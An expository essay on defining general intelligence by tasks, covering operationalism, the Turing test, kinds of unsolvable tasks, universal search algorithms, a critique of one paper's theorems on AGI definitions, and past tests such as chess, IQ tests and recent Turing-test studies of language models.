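# Operational definitions of general intelligence and the problem of unsolvable tasks

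## What is an operational definition of general intelligence?

An operational definition defines a concept by giving a test for whether it applies. Chemistry teachers use one when they call a liquid acidic if it turns blue litmus paper red. Similarly, an operational definition of general intelligence counts a system as generally intelligent if it succeeds at certain tasks. The tasks might be a typed conversation with a judge, a set of exam questions, a list of jobs or, in some mathematical theories, every problem that a computer program could generate. Many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with broad rather than task-specific ability, take this form. It is attractive because people who disagree about what a mind is can still agree on whether a machine passed. But such a definition works only if the tasks can be done, and it is easy to write down tasks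 that are impossible or may be impossible.

### Concepts and measurements

The term "operational" comes from the work of Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he produced pressures in his laboratory nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he could not tell what pressure he had reached until he devised new measures. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he concluded more generally that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

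Bridgman held that different measuring procedures define different concepts. We measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light, so he thought that, strictly speaking, "length" names two concepts. Physicists may use one word for both only because the two procedures give the same numbers wherever both can be carried out. By that standard, an exam and a conversation test would define two different concepts of intelligence, and we would need evidence to show that they were related.

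Psychology had an operational definition of intelligence four years before Bridgman's book. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a modest starting point, though people usually quote it as a joke or a confession. Boring had observed that adults who retake a test barely change their scores, and that a group keeps roughly the same ranking from one test to the next. He proposed to call whatever lay behind those regularities "intelligence" until further observation justified a wider meaning, and he regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word.

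Defining intelligence by the tests also let Boring answer complaints about them. Critics had said that timed tests were unfair to people who work slowly but accurately. Boring replied that intelligence, in the tests' sense, is like power in physics, the work done in a given time, so slow workers have less of it. Some competent army surgeons had scored low, and he saw no conflict there either. He said they had skill and knowledge, which are not intelligence as the tests test it, and had presumably acquired them later than others would have. Under his definition, no fact about the surgeons could count as evidence against the test.

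The standard objection to operationalism is that it leaves no way to ask whether a procedure measures the right thing. The philosopher Donald Gillies, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that if a measuring procedure exhausts the meaning of a concept, the procedure is automatically valid. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his formula went too far when people took it out of context. The physicist Henry Margenau questioned what counts as an operation. Counting pencil-and-paper reasoning makes the doctrine trivial, because every concept then has operations behind it, while counting only laboratory procedures makes it too restrictive. Definitions of intelligence by tasks face a similar dilemma, for different reasons.

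Later psychologists still used operational definitions, but only as provisional tools. They used them to state which observations they would treat as signs of hunger or anxiety in a given experiment, without claiming that hunger or anxiety consisted only of those signs.

### A test as definition and a test as evidence

A doctor who uses a thermometer to check for fever can wonder whether it is broken, but not if she defines fever as a high reading on that thermometer. Most of the confusion about tests of machine intelligence comes from treating a test sometimes as a measurement of intelligence and sometimes as its definition, and the best-known test shows how easily this happens.

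Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" and then replaced it, because he found the original "too meaningless to deserve discussion". The replacement was a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. (His much-quoted figure, that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes, was a forecast about computers. He did not offer it as a pass mark.)

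French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, describes Turing's proposal as "a simple operational definition of intelligence", which is the common reading. The philosopher Ned Block points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that, on this reading, the test is infallible by definition. It would be absurd to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for some irrelevant reason. James Moor, also a philosopher, instead defended the test as an inductive one, in which passing is good evidence of intelligence but later evidence can overturn the verdict.

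Turing's words don't fit well with reading the test as a definition. He raised the objection, which he called "a very strong one", that a machine might do something we ought to call thinking and still fail the game because it thinks so differently from a person. He replied only that nobody need worry about this if some machine does play well. Success is then at most sufficient for thinking, and a machine that fails might still think. Diane Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, adds that he said in a 1952 radio broadcast that he did not want to define thinking and saw no need to agree on a definition. She also rejects Moor's reading of the test as evidence of thinking. In a 1948 report, Turing had called intelligence an "emotional concept", meaning that whether it applies depends partly on the judge's state of mind. If so, Proudfoot argues, there is no observer-independent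 fact for the test to be evidence of.

When a test serves as evidence of general intelligence, an impossible question lowers every candidate's score by the same amount, and an examiner who notices can ignore it. But if general intelligence is defined as success on every question in the test, one impossible question means that no candidate can qualify.

### Five choices

Anyone who defines general intelligence by tasks has to decide five things, whether or not they write them down. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists many definitions. For example, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described AGI in 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

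The *task class* is the set of tasks a system must succeed at to meet the definition. Here it is economically valuable work, which includes surgery and roofing but presumably excludes raising one's own children. Other definitions use a much narrower class. In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five specific tasks, one of which was to go into an ordinary house and make a cup of coffee.

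The *task distribution* is the set of weights that determine how much each task counts. OpenAI's definition says "most" without giving weights, so a reader has to guess whether to count occupations, hours worked or wages paid. A machine that did all the highly paid desk work but none of the cleaning, cooking or care might pass if work were counted by wages and fail if it were counted by hours.

The *success criterion* is the rule for what counts as doing a single task. OpenAI's criterion is to outperform humans, which could mean doing the work better, faster or more cheaply, and the comparison could be with an average person or an experienced professional.

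The *pass mark* is how much of the weighted class a system must get right. The only guide is again the word "most", which suggests more than half. Marcus set a more exact mark of three out of his five tasks.

Last, the *resource budget* is the time, memory, data and tools a system may use on a task. OpenAI's definition specifies almost nothing about this budget, except that "highly autonomous" limits help from people. Yet the budget can determine the result, as it did for Boring's slow workers. One definition in the collection, published by José Hernández-Orallo and co-authors in 2021, is based on resources. Under this definition, an agent is fully general only if it covers all tasks up to an equivalent level of difficulty, where the resources a task needs determine its difficulty.

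A December 2024 press report, also noted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, shows how much these choices matter. According to the report, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it developed systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. This test is clear enough for accountants to carry out, but a single very profitable product might pass it without being generally intelligent.

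### How a task can be unsolvable

"Unsolvable" covers several quite different situations, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

An *undecidable* task is a class of yes/no questions that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. The argument that no general method exists goes back to Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a program H takes the text of any program P and any input x, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever". We could then use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of a program P and runs H to predict what P does when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. So when D is given its own text, it does the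 opposite of what H predicts, and H is wrong. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so no such program can exist, however fast the computer.

This proof applies to the infinite class of questions as a whole. Any single question about a single program has a correct answer, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. Likewise, for any hundred such questions, a correct table of answers exists, even if nobody knows how to find it. A definition runs into undecidability only if it requires a perfect score on an infinite class of tasks, and even then only for some infinite classes.

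An *intractable* task is solvable in principle, but the computation it needs, either with the best known methods or provably with any method, grows too fast for large cases to be practical. Suppose a travelling salesman wants to know whether some round trip through all his cities is shorter than a given length. Checking a proposed route takes only a little addition, but finding one by brute force could mean searching through about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips for just 20 cities. This problem belongs to NP, the class of yes/no problems for which a machine can quickly check a proposed solution whenever the answer is yes. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is *NP-hard* if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. The salesman's problem is NP-hard, and most specialists believe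 that no quick method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it.

Even if they are right, the result is about the worst case. To be NP-hard, a problem needs only some supply of hard instances that defeat any quick method, and the instances people actually meet may be easier. In 2006 a team including the mathematician William Cook found a provably shortest tour through 85,900 points taken from the layout of a computer chip. The difficulty also depends on the success criterion. When the distances behave like ordinary distances, so that a detour is never a shortcut, a quick method from the 1970s always finds a tour at most one and a half times as long as the shortest.

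A problem does not have to be NP-hard to be hard in typical cases. Much of modern cryptography relies on the belief that it is hard to recover two large random primes from their product, though nobody has shown that problem to be NP-hard. Because a theorem about the worst case doesn't settle whether a task is out of reach *in practice*, anyone who wants to show this has to specify a task distribution, meaning which cases occur and how often, and give a proof or at least evidence that the task is hard on that distribution.

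A *trap* is a situation in which one uninformed action permanently removes the chance of reward. For example, a building might have two identical doors, one leading to a lifetime of reward and the other to nothing, and both lock permanently once the visitor chooses. A second building is the same except that the doors are swapped. Each building is easy on its own, since always going left solves one and always going right solves the other. But no fixed rule is certain to succeed in both, because the visitor can't tell the buildings apart before choosing and can't try again. More computing power doesn't help, because the visitor lacks information that they can get only by risking the wrong door.

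A *faulty item* is a test question whose answer key, wording or scoring rejects correct solutions. In one of the sample exchanges in Turing's paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and receives the answer 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing probably made the error on purpose, since the machine is supposed to pass for a person. But suppose someone copied the exchange into a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) and used the printed reply as the key. A system would then have to give the wrong sum to get the point. The task itself is sound, so once someone notices the error, correcting the key fixes the item.

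For other tasks, nobody knows whether they can be solved. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The task "prove or refute Goldbach's conjecture" may have a solution that a clever system could find next year, or one too long for any physical computer to write down. The usual axioms of mathematics may also be too weak to settle it. The task is equivalent to a halting question, because a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first exception, halts if and only if the conjecture is false. If a definition of general intelligence includes open problems, its author cannot say whether it is demanding or impossible to meet.

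### What a good definition has to do

Judging repairs to a definition requires a standard, and the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) offers one in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. He takes it from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work on probability. It applies to working definitions, which set out how a researcher proposes to use a term, rather than dictionary definitions, which record how people already use it. A working definition has to meet four requirements.

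The definition should be *similar* to common usage. Wang explains that a definition of intelligence that does not apply to a normal, average human being is unacceptable because it is about something else. The definition also must not exclude non-human intelligence by definition, or be so broad that it is vacuous. Most people, for example, do not think a conventional sorting program is intelligent. The definition should also be *exact*, giving necessary and sufficient conditions that settle all realistic cases, or at least some guidance for assigning degrees. It should be *fruitful*, giving researchers a clear goal and helping them decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce. Finally, it should be *simple*.

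Wang treats all four criteria as matters of degree. Because the criteria can conflict and, as he admits, researchers weigh them subjectively, they are better for comparing two definitions than for grading one. They can still help identify a definition's weaknesses. Operational definitions tend to do well on exactness, which is the reason for having them. They are more likely to fail on similarity, since a perfectly precise test can still exclude every human being or admit the sorting program.

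If a definition of general intelligence requires a system to solve tasks that nothing can solve, no possible system, including a person, can meet it. Changing the tasks or the meaning of "solve" until something can pass may also allow a table of stored answers, or a program that does nothing, to pass.

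## What happens to such a definition when some of its tasks cannot be solved?

### Five impossible tasks in a hundred

Suppose a definition of general intelligence lists 100 tasks, each marked pass or fail, and no system can pass five of them. One of the five might be "write a program that correctly predicts whether any given program will halt on any given input", which Turing proved impossible. The effect on the definition depends on its pass mark and how it weights the tasks.

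| Rule for qualifying | Best possible score | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all 100 tasks | 95 | Nobody |
| Average at least 95, equal weights | 95 | Only a system that passes all 95 solvable tasks |
| Average at least 90, equal weights | 95 | A system that passes at least 90 of the 95 solvable tasks (94.7%) |
| Average at least 50, with 60% of the weight on the five impossible tasks | 40 | Nobody |

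A pass mark of 95 here requires success on every solvable task, even though it appears to leave room for error. A pass mark of 90 was presumably meant to allow one failure in ten, but it allows only one in nineteen of the solvable tasks. The last rule in the table has the lowest pass mark, and still nobody can meet it.

In general, if the impossible tasks carry a share *w* of the weight and a system averages *s* on the rest, its total is (1 − *w*)*s*. To reach a pass mark *m*, it needs an *s* of at least *m*/(1 − *w*), so no system can pass if *m* is greater than 1 − *w*. But authors often don't know *w*. If ten of the 100 equally weighted tasks were impossible, a system would need a perfect score on the others to reach a pass mark of 90, and if eleven were impossible, no system could reach it.

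Impossible tasks don't change the ranking of systems unless they carry all the weight, because they multiply every score by the same factor, 1 − *w*. A system that passes 90 of the solvable tasks beats one that passes 80 by 90 to 80 with equal weights, and by 37.9 to 33.7 with 60% of the weight on the five impossible tasks. This assumes a separate time limit for each task. If one limit covered the whole test, a system that quickly gave up on the impossible tasks would have more time for the others. A list with impossible tasks can therefore show which of two systems is better even when neither meets the definition built on it.

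When a definition covers infinitely many tasks, the impossible ones can't simply be counted. How much they matter depends on how the tasks are weighted, sometimes to a surprising degree. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* considers programs for a Turing machine, a model computer that reads and writes symbols while moving along a tape, which in this version has a left end. The paper counts all programs with *n* states equally and lets *n* grow. Nearly all of them soon run off the end of the tape, so a quick procedure can recognise them and determine what they do. For large enough *n*, the procedure handles more than 99% of programs correctly.

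The halting problem is still undecidable, but this way of counting gives the hard cases almost no weight. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set "almost decidable" if an algorithm can recognise a collection of cases that makes up practically all of them, and can answer correctly within that collection. If an examiner drew these Turing machine programs at random, the test would be very easy even though the problem is undecidable. It would be very hard if the examiner chose programs that search for counterexamples to open conjectures such as Goldbach's.

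### Changing what counts as solving

Changing the success criterion could also rescue the definition. The examiner could accept "this cannot be done" as the right answer to the five impossible tasks, since it is true. But then a program that gives this answer to every task passes all five. With 60% of the weight on those tasks, the program scores 60 and qualifies, while a system that passes the other 95 tasks but keeps trying at the five scores 40 and does not. Requiring a proof of impossibility would exclude the program, but would help only where somebody can find a proof.

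Two papers in the same 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* examined a subtler change. In *Limiting recursion*, Gold (1965) allowed a procedure to keep guessing forever. It solves a problem "in the limit" if, after some finite point, all its guesses are correct and the same. The halting problem can be solved by this standard. A guessing program first prints "runs forever", then runs the program being tested one step at a time and prints "halts" if it stops. The first guess is correct if the tested program never stops, and the second is correct if it does. The guessing program therefore changes its answer at most once and is right in the limit on every halting question.

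A procedure that guesses "runs forever" until it sees the program halt also "solves" Goldbach's conjecture, which is equivalent to a halting question. The guess is either correct already or will eventually be corrected. No mathematician would accept this as a solution, because it lacks the certainty of a proof. As Putnam (1965) wrote in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, even when the procedure has reached the right answer, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". Someone who watches the guesses learns that a program halts only after it has halted, which they could have learned by running it.

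With a fixed deadline for its final guess, such as an hour, the guessing program is wrong about every program that halts later. A deadline tailored to each program would work, but no algorithm can calculate one. If one could, we could decide the halting problem by waiting until the deadline and reading off the answer.

Some questions cannot be solved even in the limit. Putnam proved that the yes/no questions solvable in the limit are exactly those a machine could answer if it could look up the answer to any halting question. Whether a program halts on *every* possible input is not one of them. A definition that required success in the limit on all questions about programs would be trivial to meet for some questions and impossible for others.

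### Solving with unlimited patience

A definition can also become too weak if it allows too much time. Levin (1973), in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, studied problems like the travelling salesman problem, whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check. He stated that every such problem has an algorithm that is as fast as possible, up to a constant factor and a comparatively small additive term. He published no proof, and *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) remarks that he did not indicate his method either. Levin later recalled using constructions similar to those in Andrey Kolmogorov's work on complexity and randomness.

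The method runs all possible programs at once and checks their outputs. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains how to divide the time among them. In a simple variant by Li and Vitányi, the first program on a list gets every second step, the second gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on, so the running order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. In Levin's version, a program of *l* bits gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time. The search stops as soon as an output passes the check. If an *l*-bit program would find and check a solution in *t* steps on its own, the whole search takes at most 2ˡ × *t* steps.

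For a program of 1,000 bits, which is only about 125 characters of text, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. If that program needs a millionth of a second, the search is guaranteed to finish within about 10²⁹⁵ seconds. The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. But the factor is the same for small and large instances of a problem, so it counts as a constant, which computer scientists routinely leave out when they compare how running times grow.

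Suppose a definition counts a system as solving a problem if it is at most a constant factor slower than the best program for it. Levin search then qualifies for this whole class of problems, although it has learned nothing and contains no information specific to them. In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber attribute the method's limited use to this potentially huge slowdown. They reduce it by giving short codes to programs made from a few powerful instructions suited to the domain, so they had to supply some of the expertise themselves. By ignoring the constant factor, the definition ignores much of what we would ordinarily call skill at a problem.

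Hutter's own algorithm replaces the huge factor with 5 and, as the title of his paper suggests, applies to more than search problems. It needs a formal specification of the function to compute. It then runs three processes side by side:

- The first gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs and collects programs that provably compute the right function within a provable time limit.
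- The second, also with 10%, calculates those time limits for the input at hand.
- The third gets the remaining 80% and runs the program with the lowest limit found so far.

If some program provably solves the problem in at most *t* steps, this algorithm needs at most 5*t* steps plus two further terms. One of them doubles with every extra bit in the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, it contains a factor of 40 × 2¹⁰⁰¹, nearly 10³⁰³. Hutter calls the bounds on the constants in these terms "tremendous". He also says that the result does not help at all with poorly specified problems, which seem to include making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

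A resource budget rules out both algorithms. Given an hour on an ordinary computer, they will fail all tasks except those with extremely short solutions.

### "Impossible or empty"

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) generalizes these difficulties, arguing that a definition of AGI as a system that can solve any problem is "either mathematically impossible or conceptually empty". If the class of problems is unrestricted, or just expressive enough, it includes halting questions, and no algorithm can solve all of them unless "solve" is weakened until it means nothing. If the definition restricts the class so that success is possible, its content comes entirely from that restriction, and "universal problem solver" becomes another name for competence in a limited domain.

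The first half is right if the definition demands perfect success on an infinite class of the relevant kind. The guessing program is a good example of "solve" losing its meaning. But I think the second half overstates the case.

A car's fuel-consumption figure holds only for a standard driving cycle, but it still distinguishes cars that use a lot of fuel from those that use little. Similarly, a definition restricted to a limited class of tasks can still be useful, because the class can be very broad and succeeding at all its tasks can be very hard.

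Majumdar's remedy is to write every claim about AGI as AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*). An agent *A* qualifies only relative to a family of tasks *T*, a task distribution *μ*, a performance measure *Π* and a resource budget *B*. These are four of the five choices that any definition by tasks involves. Thresholds in the paper's nine axioms supply the pass mark. The axiom of breadth, for example, is

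P(*Π*(*τ*, *A*; *B*) ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*, for a task *τ* drawn from *μ*.

The agent must perform at level *θ* or better on all but a share *δ* of the tasks, by weight. With equal weights and *δ* = 10%, this is the rule in the table that requires an average of 90.

Majumdar's framework does not require ordinary agents to do the impossible, but two of its other axioms, as written, exclude a perfect agent. One requires that access to tools raise the agent's average performance by at least a fixed positive amount, and the other requires the same of earlier practice on similar tasks. Performance has a maximum of 1, so an agent that already scored 1 on everything without tools or practice could not improve and would fail the definition.

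### Do the theorems hold?

One of the theorems Majumdar derives from this framework states that, for a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest average score over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task. This is correct, because one of those distributions puts all the weight on that task. Requiring a good average under every weighting is therefore equivalent to the "all tasks" rule, and a single impossible task excludes every agent.

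The theorem on fragility is less secure. Majumdar concludes that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can cost an agent its AGI status, as long as there is some task it fails. Let *f* be the share of tasks, by weight, that the agent fails now. The proof scales down all the existing weights and puts a new weight *η* on one failed task. If that task had no weight before, or if we count its old weight in *f*, the share of failures becomes (1 − *η*)*f* + *η*. This exceeds the permitted *δ* only if

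*η* > (*δ* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

For an agent that fails 2% of tasks and is allowed to fail up to 10%, *η* must exceed 8/98, or about 8.2%. Other ways of moving the weight are slightly more efficient. The paper measures the distance between distributions by total variation, the largest difference in the weight they give to any set of tasks. On that measure, a disqualifying shift must exceed *δ* − *f*, which is 8 percentage points here, because the weight on failed tasks has to rise from 2% to more than 10%. An arbitrarily small shift is enough only for an agent already exactly at the limit. The formal part of the theorem covers only shifts larger than *δ*, and the claim about arbitrarily small ones does not follow from it.

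The theorem on robustness contains a plainer mistake. The robustness axiom requires that a permitted change to the tasks, such as rewording them, leave the agent's performance roughly intact on all but a share *δ* of them. Majumdar claims that the axiom fails if some change noticeably harms performance on any positive share of tasks. The last step of the proof uses the inequality 1 ≤ 1 − *δ*, which is true only if *δ* = 0, but the axioms require *δ* > 0. If *δ* is 5% and rewording harms the agent's performance on 3% of tasks, the agent still satisfies the axiom.

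Majumdar also argues that no finite test can identify qualifying agents reliably under every distribution, and that in the worst case it does no better than a coin toss. The proof compares a distribution on which the agent qualifies with one that gives a weight greater than *δ* to a task it fails. If the agent never fails under the first, and the failed task has a weight of 11% under the second, the chance that a sample of 100 tasks misses the failed one is 0.89¹⁰⁰, less than 1 in 100,000, so an examiner could easily tell the two distributions apart. But no practical sample will reliably distinguish an agent that fails 9.99% of tasks from one that fails 10.01%.

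### Rice's theorem and agents with a budget

Majumdar's most ambitious claim is that no algorithm can read an agent's program and always determine correctly whether the agent meets the definition. The paper relies on Rice's theorem, which *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) states as "no non-trivial semantic property of programs is decidable". A semantic property concerns what a program does rather than how it is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

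*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof that no algorithm can always tell which agents meet such a definition. Suppose a checker could, and let *Q* be an agent that qualifies. For any program *M*, we could build an agent that first runs *M*, ignores the result and then behaves exactly like *Q*. If *M* halts, this agent qualifies. If *M* runs forever, the agent never does anything, and we assume that such an agent fails. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do in every case.

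The combined agent has to run *M* for as long as *M* takes, but Majumdar's agents have a budget and must stop when it runs out, even if *M* would have halted a moment later. The agent's behaviour therefore shows only whether *M* halts *within the budget*. Anyone can find that out by running *M* for that long, so the contradiction disappears. Majumdar's appendix treats an agent that exceeds its budget as a computation that never ends, but the two are different, because a clock can detect when the budget is exceeded. Brossard's proof starts from equations instead of the halting problem, but it also needs programs that may run forever. Brossard observes that enumeration decides such properties for programs with bounded time and a bounded number of states.

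Rice's theorem is false for some classes of programs that always halt. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, gives the example of primitive recursive functions, which we can compute using loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. "Returns 1 when given 0" is a non-trivial property of such functions, and we can decide it by running the program once on 0. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, characterises the properties that are decidable for these and similar classes. We can determine some of these properties from the program but not just by observing its outputs.

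Guaranteeing that programs halt does not make all their properties decidable. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies a given standard for its outputs, and it recommends architectures that guarantee halting. Suppose, though, that on task number *n* an agent runs some program *M* for *n* steps, then answers incorrectly if *M* has halted and correctly otherwise. The agent always halts, but it passes every task exactly when *M* runs forever, so no algorithm can decide in general whether such agents pass every task.

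Whether Majumdar's conclusion holds therefore depends on the kind of budget. Suppose first that the budget is a fixed number of steps and that scoring each task takes a finite calculation. The agent can then read only a limited amount of any task, so there are finitely many situations to test. There may be too many to check in practice (1,000 bits of input allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities), but that makes the problem intractable, not undecidable.

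If longer tasks come with larger budgets, the agent that runs *M* for *n* steps becomes possible again, and whether an agent succeeds on every task is undecidable. Majumdar's breadth axiom allows a share *δ* of failures. If we can calculate the weights, we can test tasks until they cover 99.9% of the total weight, which gives the agent's share of failures to within 0.1 percentage points. Testing more tasks narrows this margin, so a finite calculation can determine whether an agent's share of failures is above or below *δ*, unless it is exactly *δ*.

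Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that the theorem does not make the question undecidable for each particular function. Majumdar concludes that plans for AI systems to improve themselves are "ill-posed" if they rely on a system checking its own generality or its successor's. But such a system would need to check only one or two programs, and it could build a successor that is easy to check.

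## Which past tests of machine intelligence proved too easy or impossible to pass?

The tests of machine intelligence that people have tried to use rarely include anything like the halting problem. Several proved too easy, because a machine passed them in a way that convinced most people it was not generally intelligent. Others required something that no machine could do or that no examiner could check.

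### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, said that with a successful chess machine "one would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". At the time, every strong chess player was a person who could also plan a holiday and hold a conversation. Douglas Hofstadter made the assumed link between chess and general intelligence explicit in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), guessing that any program that could beat every human player would have general intelligence. He thought such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

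In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second but could only play chess. Hofstadter's guess was wrong, and chess stopped being good evidence of broader ability, at least in machines. Anyone who had *defined* intelligence as championship chess had to call Deep Blue intelligent or give up the definition.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that researchers took up the term "AGI" because they thought projects like Deep Blue had narrowed their field. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, thought the term belittled everyone else's work. She points out that narrow goals such as games later helped to advance machine intelligence. By Wang's standards, then, chess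 was a fruitful goal even though it was a poor definition of intelligence.

### IQ tests

An IQ test covers more ground than chess, but *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a narrow program of about 960 lines of code. It recognises the type of question from keywords such as "next" and "sequence", then applies a rule for that type. Given a series of numbers, it tries a few common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by the same number each time. If the question asks for letters that end one word and begin another, it searches a word list. It has no method for six of the nine question types that Sanghi and Dowe listed as common, including odd-one-out questions and picture puzzles.

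They tried it on 12 tests from five sources:

| Source | Tests | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. | 1 | 108 |
| Eysenck | 8 | 105.5 |
| Testedich.de | 1 | 84 |
| A Norwegian test | 1 | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 1 | 59 |

The program averaged 96.3 over the 12 tests, within the range of 90 to 110 that Sanghi and Dowe took as average human intelligence. But eight of the tests came from one source. If each source counts once, the average drops to 83.3, below that range. Sanghi and Dowe also helped the program by reformatting most of the questions before entering them and, for multiple-choice questions they could not enter, giving it the average score for random guessing.

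Even so, a program this simple should not score above 100 on any test of general intelligence. It could because IQ tests rely on the fact that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. An examiner can therefore infer something about a person's other abilities from their skill with number series. The program's scores of 112.5 on one Eysenck test and 59 on the I.Q. Test Labs test show that its skill with number series was almost no guide to its other abilities.

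Later programs produced equally odd results. Gizmag reported that a puzzle-solving program from the University of Gothenburg scored 150 on non-verbal IQ tests, which would place it above nearly all people if taken at face value. MIT Technology Review (2015) described an advanced system that matched the score of a four-year-old.

In 2011 Douglas Detterman, who edited the journal *Intelligence*, challenged computer scientists to build a machine that could take new tests that he and his colleagues would write. He doubted that anyone would try soon. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012) replied that the 2003 program had already done quite well on standard tests. But Detterman's tests would have been harder, because nobody could have studied the questions beforehand and written a rule for each type.

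In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski proposed defining artificial intelligence by the goal of building systems that score well on intelligence tests. They expected readers to find this "preposterously narrow", and answered that some of the tests are much richer than people suppose.

### The Turing test

Sanghi and Dowe thought that IQ tests were easy for a program mainly because the questions don't depend on earlier answers. In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator who gets a suspicious answer can ask a follow-up question.

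For decades no machine came close to passing the Turing test. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs tried to fool expert judges, offered a grand prize for a system that passed robustly. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), nobody ever won it, and the contest ended in 2020. Interest revived with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. When the partner was a bot, players recognised it only 60% of the time.

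An interrogator who talks to one witness at a time can pass every machine by calling everyone human. Turing's original game avoids this by making the interrogator choose between two witnesses. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used this version and reported what they called the first evidence of a machine passing it. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a replication with longer conversations. In the original trial, 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants took turns as interrogator and witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the person.

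| System | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Meta makes LLaMa. The persona was a set of instructions to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. In the replication, 205 new participants had 15 minutes per game. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports win rates of 59% for GPT-5, 56% for LLaMa and 17% for ELIZA.

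Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, meaning that chance could explain any shortfall. GPT-4.5 without the persona passed with online participants, winning 42% of its 76 games, but failed with students, winning only 28%. The rule is easier to satisfy in a smaller trial, and with a handful of games almost any chatbot would pass. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by checking that ELIZA failed and by testing whether any machine did significantly better than 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona did so in both groups, so its result doesn't depend on a lenient rule.

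It is less clear what the result shows about intelligence. ELIZA, which matches patterns in the user's sentences, did about as well as GPT-4o. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making it better at reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from judging that the witness who lacked knowledge was the human, so a machine does better if it hides what it knows, much as Turing's imaginary machine got its sum wrong. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness."

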